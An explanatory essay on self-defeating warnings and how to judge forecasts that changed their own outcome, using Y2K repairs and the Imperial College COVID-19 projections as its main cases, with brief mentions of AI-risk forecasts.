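# Self-defeating AI warnings and how to judge forecasts that changed the outcome

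## What makes a warning defeat itself, and why does a quiet outcome prove so little?

A self-defeating warning prompts a response that makes the predicted harm less likely or smaller. It is the counterpart of the self-fulfilling prophecy, which the sociologist Robert Merton described in the 1940s. In his example, customers hear that a sound bank is about to fail, rush to withdraw their savings, and so ruin it. Both are performative forecasts, meaning that publishing them changes the probability of the event they predict. Forecasts of epidemics and military attacks can have this effect. On one reading, the alarm over the Y2K bug, a date fault that programmers raced to repair before 1 January 2000, did too.

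Such a warning is hard to judge afterwards, because no disaster follows whether the warning worked or was baseless. Anyone who looks only at the outcome will judge the two cases alike, probably as false alarms.

### From warning to changed outcome

In 1963, the philosopher Roger Buck gave a standard example of a self-defeating warning. An agricultural economist expects a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and switch so much land to other uses that the glut never comes. The price may even rise a little. The process has four steps: a warning, a belief, a response and a changed outcome.

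Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, turns Buck's case into a set of conditions. A theory is self-defeating when it once predicted some quantity correctly but now predicts it wrongly, people believed the new prediction, and what they did because of that belief was sufficient to make the prediction false.

That is too strict for most warnings. Few responses guarantee anything, and people board up their windows without being sure that the storm will hit. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) offers a looser definition, calling a prediction "weakly self-frustrating" if publishing it lowers the probability of the predicted event. Suppose an engineer warns that a dam has a 40% chance of failing, and the warning prompts repairs that lower the chance to 10%. The warning has defeated itself in this sense even if the dam then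 breaks.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines a self-defeating prophecy as a forecast F for which F ≠ P(Y | do(F)), where Y is the outcome and "do(F)" means that someone actually issues F. The engineer announced 40%, and the announcement made the probability 10%, so the two sides differ. For some events no announced forecast can be accurate, because announcing any number moves the probability away from it. The inequality also holds for a forecast that was wrong from the start for ordinary reasons. A forecast defeats itself only if issuing it caused the error, which is hard to establish afterwards.

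Unlike Buck's economist, who presumably wanted to be right, people who warn of disasters usually hope to be wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about an AI oracle, a system built to answer questions about the future: users who ask it to identify risks want predictions that negate themselves.

A warning defeats itself only if the threat is real, people listen, and their response prevents the harm. If nobody listens, events test the warning much as if its author had kept it private. If people listen but respond badly, the harm arrives, and the warning looks good while the response does not. If the threat was never real, people may believe the warning and act on it with nothing to prevent, which looks exactly like success from the outside.

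Luck can also produce a quiet outcome. Storm Charles reached mainland Portugal on 11 November 2026. The government closed every school and all non-essential public services, and the storm passed without major damage, according to Associated Press' *Portugal closes all schools and non-essential services ahead of a major Atlantic* (2026). Critics had attacked the same government for its slow response to a series of storms in January and February, according to The Straits Times' *Portugal cancels 200-plus flights, shuts schools as Storm Charles hits* (2026). This time they attacked the cost of the precautions, according to Euronews' *Portogallo, tempesta Charles meno grave del previsto* (2026).

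In *The Preparedness Paradox*, Pande (2026) uses the episode to illustrate how successful precautions make a danger look exaggerated. The officials' own account does not fit this well. According to Félix (2026), in *Tempestade Charles. Ponto de situação da Proteção Civil*, they defended the precautions but said the country was spared the worst because the wind had weakened. Closing schools can reduce harm by keeping children off flooded roads, but it does not affect the wind, so the meteorologists' wind forecast can be checked whatever the government does. The economist's forecast of wheat prices can't be checked in this way, because the response to it changes the prices.

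### Two paradoxes with similar names

The preparedness paradox is the tendency to think a danger was small because preparation kept the damage small. (The phrase is older than this use of it. In 1949 the American general Omar Bradley applied it to a budget problem, that an army strong enough for its missions might bankrupt the country.)

To judge a response, people need to compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the response. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly. Averted harm is the harm that would have occurred in it minus the harm that did occur. In *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it*, Boudry applied this to Britain's first COVID-19 lockdown. He argued that its critics should ask how many people would have died without it, which the actual death toll does not tell them. He allowed that the epidemiologists'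 projections might be wrong for other reasons, but argued that a low death toll under lockdown could not show that they were.

Everyday experience makes the mistake worse. *Mechanics of pandemics* explains that when a disease is severe and hospital beds are few, controls have to keep infections very low to stop hospitals from overflowing. Most people then don't know anyone who is ill, so the better the controls work, the less people see of the reason for them. Pande borrows a starker example from the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who imagines a legislator pushing through a law requiring locked, reinforced cockpit doors just before 11 September 2001. Airlines complain about the expense, the attacks never happen, and nobody learns that the doors prevented them.

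During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people called this the "prevention paradox", but the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had described a different paradox by that name in 1981. More cases of a disease can occur among many people at small risk than among a few at high risk, so a measure that does a population much good may offer little to each person who takes part, as *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* recounts. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high‐risk screening*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues found this pattern in a group they followed for 29 years. Most future dementia cases arose among people at normal risk, and most people at high risk never developed the disease.

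Rose's paradox would remain even if everyone knew exactly how many cases a measure had averted, because each participant would still have gained very little. The preparedness paradox would vanish, since it depends on a mistake about the past. The two are easy to confuse because both weaken support for prevention. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* notes that a measure can seem unrewarding to participants when many people are asked to change their behaviour to prevent comparatively few cases.

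### Four combinations, three of them quiet

A threat counts as real if serious harm was likely without a response, and a response counts as effective if it would stop most of that harm. There are four combinations, depending on whether the threat is real and whether the response is effective.

| | Effective response | Ineffective response |
|---|---|---|
| **Real threat** | Quiet: the response averted the harm | Harm, barring luck |
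| **No real threat** | Quiet: there was nothing to avert | Quiet: there was nothing to avert |

Three of the four cells describe quiet outcomes, but only the top left one describes a self-defeating warning. The outcome in the top right cell can also be quiet through luck. Storm Charles belongs in the top row if the forecasters had good evidence, regardless of which column the school closures fall in.

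The table also assumes that the danger has had enough time to appear. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives the example of an elderly president, who it estimates has about a 4% chance of developing dementia each year. Sensible people raise the alarm long before that happens, so we should expect several years of apparent false alarms. Its author admits to having been lulled by them, even though after two years of not paying attention there was an 8% chance that dementia had begun unnoticed.

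### How much a quiet outcome should change a belief

We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate how much a quiet outcome proves. In this example, the initial probability that the threat is real is 50%. If it is real, the probability of a quiet outcome is 80% with the response and 10% without it. If it is not real, a quiet outcome is certain.

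Picture 200 such warnings, 100 about real threats and 100 about imaginary ones. If people respond to all of them, 80 of the real threats end quietly along with all 100 imaginary ones. That makes 180 quiet outcomes, 80 of them hiding a real threat, or 44%. If nobody responds, only 10 real threats pass quietly, and they make up 10 of 110 quiet outcomes, or 9%. As formulas:

- With the response: (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.90 ≈ 44%
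- Without it: (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 9%

So a quiet outcome is strong evidence against the warning if nobody acted, but only weak evidence if people acted well. This result depends mostly on the 0.8. An observer who thinks it equally likely that the response worked as hoped or did nothing would average 0.8 and 0.1 to get 0.45, and would end up with a 31% probability that the warning was right. Two people who agree about the prior and the outcome can therefore still disagree about the warning if they disagree about whether the response worked.

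In this set-up, a quiet outcome can never raise the probability that the threat was real, so it doesn't support the person who issued the warning either. Even with a perfect response, where a real threat would be certain to end quietly, the probability stays at 50%.

Kopec does the same kind of analysis with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means that the observation is worthless as evidence. Here the ratio is 0.8 with the response and 0.1 without. Kopec uses a toy election to show that publishing a prediction does not always move the ratio towards 1. Three voters, A, B and C, flip coins to choose between candidates X and Y. The hypothesis is that A will vote for X, and the prediction drawn from it is that X will win. If the prediction is not announced, X wins with probability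 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false, a ratio of 3. If the announcement makes B certain to vote for X, the ratio falls to 2. Suppose instead that A votes first, and that B and C both vote for X if A chose Y but otherwise flip coins. The ratio is then 3/4, so X's victory counts against the hypothesis. If B and C both vote for X when A chose X, and otherwise flip coins, the ratio rises to 4. No standard discount therefore applies to published predictions, and judging one requires finding out how people reacted to it.

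### When "our warning prevented it" is an excuse

The opposite danger, which is just as serious, is that forecasters can excuse any failed prediction, even a baseless one, by saying their warning prevented the harm. If someone warns of a disaster every year and credits the warning each time none occurs, no quiet year can count against their claim. A forecaster who says a warning averted harm is making a causal claim and needs separate evidence for it.

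Investigators can look for that evidence along the chain by checking whether the people who mattered heard the warning and believed it, whether they then did something they would not have done anyway, and whether they did it in time and on a scale that could plausibly have stopped the harm. An intermediate indicator helps because investigators can check it even if the harm never comes. This is an observable step on the way to the predicted harm, such as a failed test or a blocked attempt.

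Harel also proposes checking earlier predictions from the same theory when a forecaster blames a miss on people's reactions. The excuse is more credible if those predictions were true than if they also failed. Harel prefers this comparison over time to asking what would have happened otherwise, which scientists cannot measure. The test is useful for wheat prices but less so for a first-of-its-kind catastrophe, which has no earlier predictions to check. It also cannot show that the reactions caused the miss, since the world may have changed between the earlier predictions and the later one for other reasons. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) finds a similar problem in prediction markets, where traders bet on events and the price serves as a public probability. When a market gives an outcome 85% and it doesn't happen, part of the miss may come from supporters who relaxed because of the price. Observational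 data cannot separate that part from plain error, because they do not show what would have happened without that price.

Sceptics can point to a long list of alarms. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, calls thirty years of predicted "cyber doom" a failed script. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, collects a century of forecasts of civilisation-ending war, including the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's 1979 claim that the world was moving towards a nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Because Morgenthau said nothing could prevent the war, he could not later claim that his warning had helped to do so. Whether the other warnings defeated themselves is more open than Mueller allows. He quotes with approval a newspaper's view that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to", and warnings are one of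 the things that lead societies to decide. Finding out whether these warnings had that effect requires more evidence than a list of quiet outcomes.

### Scoring forecasts and comparing responses

Mueller also objects to forecasts that give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. If humanity survives the decade, he writes, the alarmists can announce that they were "90 percent right". He is correct that one quiet decade hardly tests a 10% forecast. Forecasters therefore look at calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a person is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should happen. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts.

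The Brier score grades each forecast separately, as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, though some papers add a minus sign, which reverses the direction. After a quiet decade, the 10% forecast scores 0.01, a 1% forecast scores 0.0001, and a 90% forecast scores 0.81, so the 90% forecast is penalized heavily while the other two are barely separated.

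The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect the best score by reporting what they believe, provided the forecast does not affect the event. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 from reporting 70%, 0.25 from reporting 50%, and 0.30 from reporting 100%. If the rule used the plain difference instead of the square, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%, and would do best to exaggerate. Warnings, however, can affect the event. If an official announces a 90% chance of disaster and this prompts repairs that cut the chance to 10%, the official can expect a poor score of about 0.73, even though the work may have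 been excellent.

The main hazard in judging the response to a warning is confounding, which occurs when something that affects both the response and the outcome makes the response look more or less effective than it is. Suppose that towns beside a river buy the most sandbags and also flood the most. A raw comparison with towns on higher ground would suggest that sandbags cause floods. If rich towns buy more sandbags and also have better drains, a raw comparison with poorer towns would make the sandbags look more effective than they are.

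## Was the Y2K computer bug a disaster averted or a false alarm?

The Y2K bug (short for "year 2000") came from storing years as two digits. Programmers in the 1960s wrote 65 for 1965 because computer memory was expensive and few of them expected their programs to last until the end of the century, but many programs were still in use then. A computer that stores the year 2000 as 00 may treat it as 1900, and so make errors when it sorts, compares or subtracts dates on either side of New Year 2000. For example, it would calculate the length of a ten-year loan made in 1995 as 5 − 95 = −90 years.

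Some of these errors came early. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) recalls that in 1992 an American infant class invited a woman of 104 to join its four-year-olds, because she was born in "88". The two main fixes were to rewrite every date with four digits, or to keep two digits and have the program read, say, 00 to 19 as the 2000s and everything else as the 1900s. The second was cheaper but only postponed the problem. Embedded systems, the chips built into lifts, pumps and medical equipment, were harder to deal with because their owners often did not know which ones kept track of the date.

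The warnings ranged from billing errors to the collapse of civilisation. In *Year 2000 Recession?* (1998), the economist Ed Yardeni told readers to "Prepare for the worst. Hope for the best." According to Archives of IT, the research firm Forrester predicted serious failings in essential systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations. Thomas puts the worldwide cost of preparing at $300 billion to $500 billion, but admits the evidence for the figure is poor. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts the American share at about $100 billion. The new year brought hundreds of reported computer faults but no serious disruption anywhere.

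### Moving the clocks forward

Thomas, who led Deloitte's international Y2K services for several years, thinks the repairs prevented serious harm. His best evidence comes from tests in which people set a system's clock to the end of 1999. When Chrysler did this at a car assembly plant in mid-1997, the security system let nobody in or out, and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have paid its workers. A Swedish utility tried it on a nuclear reactor in 1998, expecting nothing to happen, and the computers shut the reactor down. At the Millennium Dome in London, error messages scrolled off the screen faster than anyone could read them. Britain's Ministry of Defence also found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing, though Thomas doesn't say whether a clock test revealed it.

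An engineer could test a single unrepaired machine to see what 1 January 2000 would do to it while there was still time to act. Few warnings can be checked this way. For example, nobody can run next winter's epidemic in advance to see how it would go without a lockdown. One commenter on *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, an online post about Thomas's lecture, thought that being able to test in advance must have been the decisive reason the repair effort succeeded.

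A clock test shows what a machine would do, but the harm also depends on how people respond. Chrysler's workers would have found the gates locked on a holiday weekend, and somebody would presumably have forced them open. The tests also found many machines with no faults. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers, found date functions in about a tenth of them, and found faults in 4% of those, or roughly three machines. Some systems were too big to test. In *The Millennium Bug*, the security engineer Ross Anderson (1999) reports that the electricity industry experts he spoke to worried most about the central systems that dispatch power, because nobody could try them out beforehand.

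The faults that repairers missed caused the kinds of errors they had predicted. In the last days of December 1999, card machines in British shops, which looked four working days ahead, began rejecting valid cards, and retailers put their lost sales at $5 million. In the most serious case, software that nine British hospitals used for tests in pregnancy miscalculated mothers' ages from January 2000, and more than 150 women received wrong results. Some had a high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome but were told they needed no further tests. Thomas also lists 15 reactor shutdowns, but his source is a news item that has since disappeared. The Senate committee recorded minor faults at seven nuclear plants, none of them in safety systems.

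### Countries and firms that did little

In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) argues that most of the money was wasted. He had predicted this in newspaper columns before the date, so he and Thomas were both defending positions they already held. He points to the places that prepared least. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only their critical systems. Eastern Europe ignored the problem almost entirely. Nextgov (1999) reported that some members of the US Congress had singled out China, Russia and Italy as likely to have trouble. Russia's defence ministry had skipped line-by-line checks of its code for lack of time. A British campaign group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to stay out of Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. None of these countries suffered serious disruption, and neither did the many small firms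 that had made no preparations.

This is strong evidence, because few people there had acted on the warning. The specific prediction that unprepared countries would suffer badly was wrong.

Quiggin adds that 1999 should have shown what to expect from the rollover. Many systems were already handling 2000 dates that year, because they looked ahead or because their organisation's 2000 financial year had begun. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of all Y2K failures to occur in 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% over the rest of that year. On those figures, 2000 would bring about twice as many failures as 1999. Quiggin reasons that since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was zero.

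A forecast of zero critical failures is too confident. If such failures strike at random, a year in which three are expected will still pass without any about 5% of the time, so a quiet 1999 could not rule out five or six in 2000. The argument survives this correction, because five or six failures are still far from social collapse. A bigger problem is that 1999 came after years of repairs. Except at organisations that had done little, the quiet that year, like the quiet in 2000, could mean either that the repairs worked or that the threat was small. Failures also come at different times in different systems. Accounting software tends to fail early because it processes future dates, whereas a Gartner chart reprinted by the Senate committee shows failures of embedded systems bunching at the rollover itself. The quiet of 1999 was therefore a fair test of badly prepared accounts departments,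 but it hardly tested control equipment.

Y2K faults also occurred in 1999. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American effort, cited surveys in which over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches. The public had heard about almost none of them. The Council took this as a sign that the bug was everywhere and that most faults were easy to fix. Quiggin, who quotes the passage, is more certain that most faults were easy to fix. Most small firms had waited for things to break and then repaired them, a policy known as "fix on failure". He thinks this policy would also have worked for large firms and governments, except for a few essential systems.

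### Did the unprepared rely on other people's repairs?

Defenders of the spending reply that late starters benefited from work that others had done. According to an article in The Conversation, suppliers issued software patches worldwide, which protected customers who had done nothing. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national programmes under the auspices of the United Nations, reported that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 and that people expected the price to pass $4 by 1998, but automated tools cut it to a few pennies. Late starters could also use the results of earlier tests on power plants, telephone systems and lifts, which had found serious risks in only a small number of situations.

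Some of the laggards had also done more than their reputation suggests. The Center divided each country's Y2K spending for 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a rough proxy for its number of digital systems. Thomas quotes results of about $195 per line in the United States and $97 in Italy, about half the American rate. Pentagon analysts had misjudged other countries as well. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* reports that John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said they may have assumed the rest of the world ran its businesses as Americans did.

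Quiggin answers that the free-riding argument undermines the case for spending so much. If safety depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices, Italy could not have relied on checks done in other countries. If it could rely on them, Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, should have done the same.

The first half of this answer is only partly right. A patch for a standard program works in any country, and a test that clears one model of pump clears it everywhere. But an organisation that wrote its own software cannot borrow a repair for it, though cheap tools make the job faster. If patches explain why so little went wrong, the trouble in less prepared countries should have been mostly in local, custom-built systems. The Senate committee's list of incidents contains some cases that look like this. Courthouse systems failed in Naples and Venice, a court in Bari lost its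 data for 1999, and 20 small Italian towns reported problems. However, the list is too incomplete to settle the matter. The committee noted that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had found many there. Under-reporting on this scale can hide minor failures like those in the courthouses, though it could not have hidden a national blackout.

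The second half of Quiggin's answer is harder to dismiss. A single country could have saved money by waiting, provided that others went first. But in 1996 waiting looked unwise, because prices seemed about to rise. It looked much better by early 1999, when Quiggin thinks the evidence was good enough to change course, but most of the money had been spent by then. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says* gives an estimate of $114 billion for American spending between 1995 and 2001, of which $29 billion fell in 1999. Even if Americans had stopped all repairs in January 1999, they would have saved only about a quarter of the total, plus whatever they spent after 1999. The rest may have been wasteful in hindsight, but it was spent before anyone could see how quiet 1999 would be.

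The Senate committee's explanation of events abroad also supports Quiggin's argument more than the case for heavy spending. Many countries that started late turned their computers' clocks back, or switched to manual operation and kept extra staff on duty overnight. These measures were cheap and appear to have worked.

### One university's systems, and one engineer's forecasts

Anderson published his study of Cambridge University on 11 December 1999, so hindsight cannot have shaped it. The university had more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which ran hospital clinics, particle accelerators, student housing and ordinary offices. Each listed its systems, picked out the critical ones, and tested them or asked the supplier about them. Most were fine. Most of the rest needed only a manual date change in January, and others would fail in ways that did not matter to their users. The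 university had to replace some radiation counters, two door-entry systems and three burglar alarms. Anderson concluded that none of the bugs would have had a serious effect even if everyone had ignored them until January. He pointed out that if a door-entry system failed, someone could fit a metal lock in half an hour.

Anderson's study can't show that the manufacturers' work was unnecessary, because he set aside the systems that suppliers had already patched when he looked for potential catastrophes. Those systems included all the major equipment that the bug affected, such as magnetic resonance scanners. The study therefore shows that Cambridge's own efforts achieved little once the manufacturers had done their part, and it fits the free-riding reply rather well. Anderson also left out electricity and other outside supplies, which the university depended on whatever it did itself.

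In July 1998, eighteen months before the year 2000 began, Anderson gave a university seminar his probabilities for how the bug would affect the area around Cambridge. They add up to 100%, so they can be read as a forecast over four outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious national disruption, such as power cuts of more than 48 hours | 5% | Yes, it did not happen |
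| Lesser but significant disruption, such as the loss of some local utilities | 15% | Yes, it did not happen |
| Indirect disruption from business failures abroad | 60% | Only after deciding what caused later economic trouble |
| No measurable damage to the economy | 20% | Only after deciding what counts as measurable |

The first two forecasts look sensible, although the absence of two unlikely events is a weak test. The other two are harder to score. Anderson thought that failures abroad would most probably affect Cambridge by ending the boom in share prices. Shares did fall later in 2000, but a scorer would have to show that computer failures abroad caused the fall, and there is little sign that they did. "No measurable damage" is not obviously true either, given the shops that lost sales to faulty card machines.

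Anderson's Brier score, the sum of the squared errors over all four outcomes, is 0.225 if the third outcome occurred and 1.025 if the fourth did, where lower is better. Giving each outcome 25% would score 0.75 either way. So Anderson did either much better or clearly worse than someone who knew nothing, depending on a definition that nobody wrote down in 1998. Even a perfect score would not show what the repairs had achieved, because he was forecasting for a country that was making them.

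His behaviour shows how his view changed. In 1996, partly because of the bug, he bought a secluded country house with a wood stove and a well. By December 1999 the well had broken, and he wasn't sure he could be bothered to fix it.

### Why nobody took the blame for overspending

Quiggin thinks that incentives would have led to heavy spending whether or not the danger was large. A manager who argued for fixing systems only when they failed would get modest credit for saving money, but could be blamed for any breakdown that people attributed to the bug. Arguing for checking everything carried very little risk, because an uneventful January would look like a success. The threat of lawsuits added to the pressure, especially in the United States, where Quiggin thinks a firm that had skipped repairs and then suffered a breakdown would almost certainly have lost in court. He suggests that this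 is one reason English-speaking countries spent so much more freely than others.

Others had their own reasons to encourage the spending. Thomas, who is not a Y2K sceptic, says that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew contained no clock, so that customers would have to buy replacements. One Cambridge department requested a new microwave oven as part of its Y2K preparations.

Fear of blame could also discourage preparation. In the mid-1980s Anderson's manager at a British bank warned that its new accounting package would start to fail in 1999. The directors had already approved the package, the response was vitriolic, and the manager resigned. In 1997 Britain's Medical Devices Agency declined to pool information about which hospital equipment was safe, saying it could not verify the claims. Hospitals across the country then wrote separately to the same manufacturers and received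 the same evasive letters. Quiggin's account fits the last two years before 2000, when everyone had heard of the bug, but earlier the person at risk was the one who raised the alarm.

If his account is right even for those years, the amount organisations spent is poor evidence of the danger they faced. Robin Guenier, in *Y2K aftermath*, written when he was head of Taskforce 2000, defends the spending as a form of fire insurance, which nobody regrets buying just because their house didn't burn down. But whether insurance is worth buying depends on its price, and Guenier himself allows that companies perhaps spent too much. He adds that he knew of no major organisation that cut back its project as it learned more. That could mean that people worried more the closer they looked, or that nobody had anything to gain by cutting back.

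The official reviews did not establish whether the repairs were worth their cost. The Senate committee judged that the effort was justified because the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 made inaction look too dangerous. This reasonably defends the decision but does not estimate the harm averted, and the committee was reviewing a campaign in which it had taken part. According to Quiggin, the President's Council devoted most of its final report to its own activities, and the Australian government's 17-page review did not try to weigh costs against benefits. A later study, *Value Implications of Investments in Information Technology*, found that the market value of large American companies rose, on average, with their Y2K spending. It attributes this to new systems that prepared firms for online business, which is a side benefit and does not show how many failures the repairs prevented.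 In *Y2K*, looking back after 25 years, Quiggin found almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how dangerous the bug had been, and hardly anyone who had changed their mind.

### Which systems needed the repairs

The warning was sound for the large business systems that run bank accounts, payrolls and benefits, and the repairs very probably averted serious harm. This software handles dates constantly, programmers could find the fault in the code, and the Cooperation Center was certain that many such systems would have stopped completely. At Anderson's old bank, 180-day deposits would have failed first, then 90-day deposits, and finally ordinary current accounts. Fix on failure would not have worked here, since changing software of that size can take years. Quiggin now agrees that the bug was a serious problem for big organisations with such systems, and that the repair effort succeeded.

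Fix on failure also works only if someone notices the failure. The hospitals' pregnancy software kept giving plausible but wrong results until a health visitor in Yorkshire wondered why so many babies were being born with Down's syndrome. Advance checks were worth paying for in medical and safety systems, and in weapons such as Rapier that may sit idle until they are needed, even though most found nothing wrong.

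The alarm about embedded chips was mostly false. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2% to 3% of them would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, test results suggested a rate of 0.001%. Thomas cites a British government figure of about 7 billion embedded systems worldwide. With that many systems, the projected number of failures would drop from at least 140 million to about 70,000. Most of that drop seems to be due to better information rather than repair. The Cooperation Center found that when embedded systems did go wrong, they often gave managers incorrect information but did not interrupt service.

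Quiggin is also right about most small firms and office computers. Resetting a date or writing invoices by hand for a week cost less than hiring a consultant to look for faults in advance.

Y2K frightened people because small failures might spread from one system to the next until whole economies stopped. Thomas says this didn't happen because systems depended on each other less tightly than people had thought, and because the largest companies had repaired the links in their supply chains. The looser connections would have protected everyone even without repairs. No test could separate their effect from that of the repairs, because nobody could set every clock in an economy forward at once.

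## When does a projection of what happens without action count as a failed prediction?

Epidemiologists and climate scientists have no equivalent of the Y2K clock test, so they run models under stated assumptions. The most alarming result often comes from a no-action scenario, a projection of what would happen if nobody responded. If people then respond and prevent the projected harm, critics may call the projection a failed prediction.

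*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of model. Forecasting models are meant to predict what will happen, using everything their builders know. Scenario models are meant to describe what would happen under a particular set of circumstances, whether or not anyone expects those circumstances to occur.

A forecast is wrong if events turn out differently. A scenario projection is harder to refute, because it applies only if its assumptions hold. "If you drop that glass, it will break" isn't refuted if you don't drop the glass. It may still be false, since the glass might be plastic and survive the fall.

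### Report 9 and the 510,000 deaths

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson published its ninth report on COVID-19, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). The team simulated the spread of the virus between individual people in households, schools and workplaces. They assumed that each case would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die. They projected that, with no control measures and no change in behaviour, 81% of people would catch the virus, and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. As a rough check on the British figure, 81% of 65 million people is about 53 million infections, and 0.9% of those is about 470,000 deaths.

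The team also modelled two responses, mitigation and suppression. Mitigation meant isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping the over-70s apart from others. Suppression added distancing by everyone. The last row shows the report's range of deaths under the fullest measures, as given in *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities*.

| Condition | Projected deaths in Great Britain | Did the condition hold? |
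|---|---|---|
| No controls and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | No |
| Mitigation | About 250,000 | No, the government abandoned this policy within days |
| Suppression | 5,600 to 48,000 | Roughly, during the first lockdown |

The next day, Axios' *Dire new report forces U.S. and U.K. to change course* (2020) gave the 510,000 and 2.2 million figures along with the condition they depended on, and credited them with quickly changing strategy in both countries. Britain went into lockdown on 23 March.

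Later accounts often dropped the condition. A graphic on social media listed 500,000 COVID-19 deaths among Ferguson's failed predictions, a claim that The Ferret's *Fact check* (2020) rated false. Academic writers made mistakes too. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink* gives the date of the projected deaths as "by mid-April", but Ferguson's team expected daily deaths to peak after about three months, and critical care beds to run out in the second week of April. Biggs and Littlejohn, writing in March 2021, describe the figures as predictions for a world without "some kind of coordinated pandemic response", which leaves out the other half of the condition, that people would not change their behaviour on their own.

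That half matters a great deal. Galanis, Di Guilmi and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of Non-pharmaceutical interventions in reducing the COVID-19 contagion*, report that physical distancing in the UK increased before the official measures began. A Britain without a lockdown would therefore probably have had fewer than 510,000 deaths, even if the model was right. Anyone who credits the lockdown with the whole difference between 510,000 and the actual toll is misreading the scenario as badly as those who call it a failed prediction. (Sweden, which relied more on voluntary distancing, offers a partial check on how much this matters.)

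Ferguson told the New Statesman in July 2020 that 500,000 deaths was "never really going to happen". This was consistent with what his team had written in March, when it called the absence of any response "unlikely" and spontaneous changes in behaviour "highly likely". He said the number that changed policy was the 250,000 deaths expected if Britain did everything short of a lockdown. That warning was also more useful, because it described a policy that ministers were considering.

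Critics can fairly object that a scenario nobody expects can mislead people, especially when it produces the biggest number. The team put "unlikely" in brackets, then wrote "we would predict approximately 510,000 deaths". *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* adds that Ferguson repeated figures of this size to the press. *The coronavirus response* notes that the report compared outcomes with and without interventions, and that the results looked dramatic. Almost any policy will look impressive if the baseline is a world where people carry on as normal while hundreds of thousands die. The best defence of such a baseline is its simplicity, since a more realistic one requires guessing how frightened people will behave.

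Even the no-action baseline was uncertain. A second team projected 350,000 UK deaths in an unmitigated epidemic, according to NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*. That is 160,000 fewer than the Imperial figure. We can't tell from the eventual death toll which team was closer, because both projections assumed an unmitigated epidemic, which didn't happen.

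Ferguson did make a forecast that month, and it was too low rather than too high. In late March he said that, with the restrictions in place, UK deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000 and could be much lower. People misreported this as a retreat from the 500,000 figure (Truth or Fiction, 2020), although the two numbers rested on different conditions. By 1 June, England alone had 45,130 COVID-19 deaths, according to *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*. That toll was also close to the top of the team's projected range for suppression, which covered all of Great Britain over two years. Late controls may explain part of the gap, but the team projected too few deaths for the conditions that came closest to holding.

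According to the same graphic, Ferguson predicted 65,000 British deaths from swine flu in 2009, when 457 people died. The 65,000 figure was a "reasonable worst case" for planners, meaning an upper limit on what might plausibly happen, rather than a no-action scenario. Its defenders therefore don't need to claim that the response saved 64,500 lives. An official review still called its publication "unhelpful", The Ferret reports.

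### The Ebola projection of 2014

In September 2014, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014), published by researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), projected how the epidemic would grow in Liberia and Sierra Leone without additional interventions or changes in behaviour, such as safer burials. The researchers fitted a spreadsheet model to the cases reported by the end of August and extended the trend, which gave about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015. They estimated 2.5 true cases for every reported one, which raised the total to 1.4 million.

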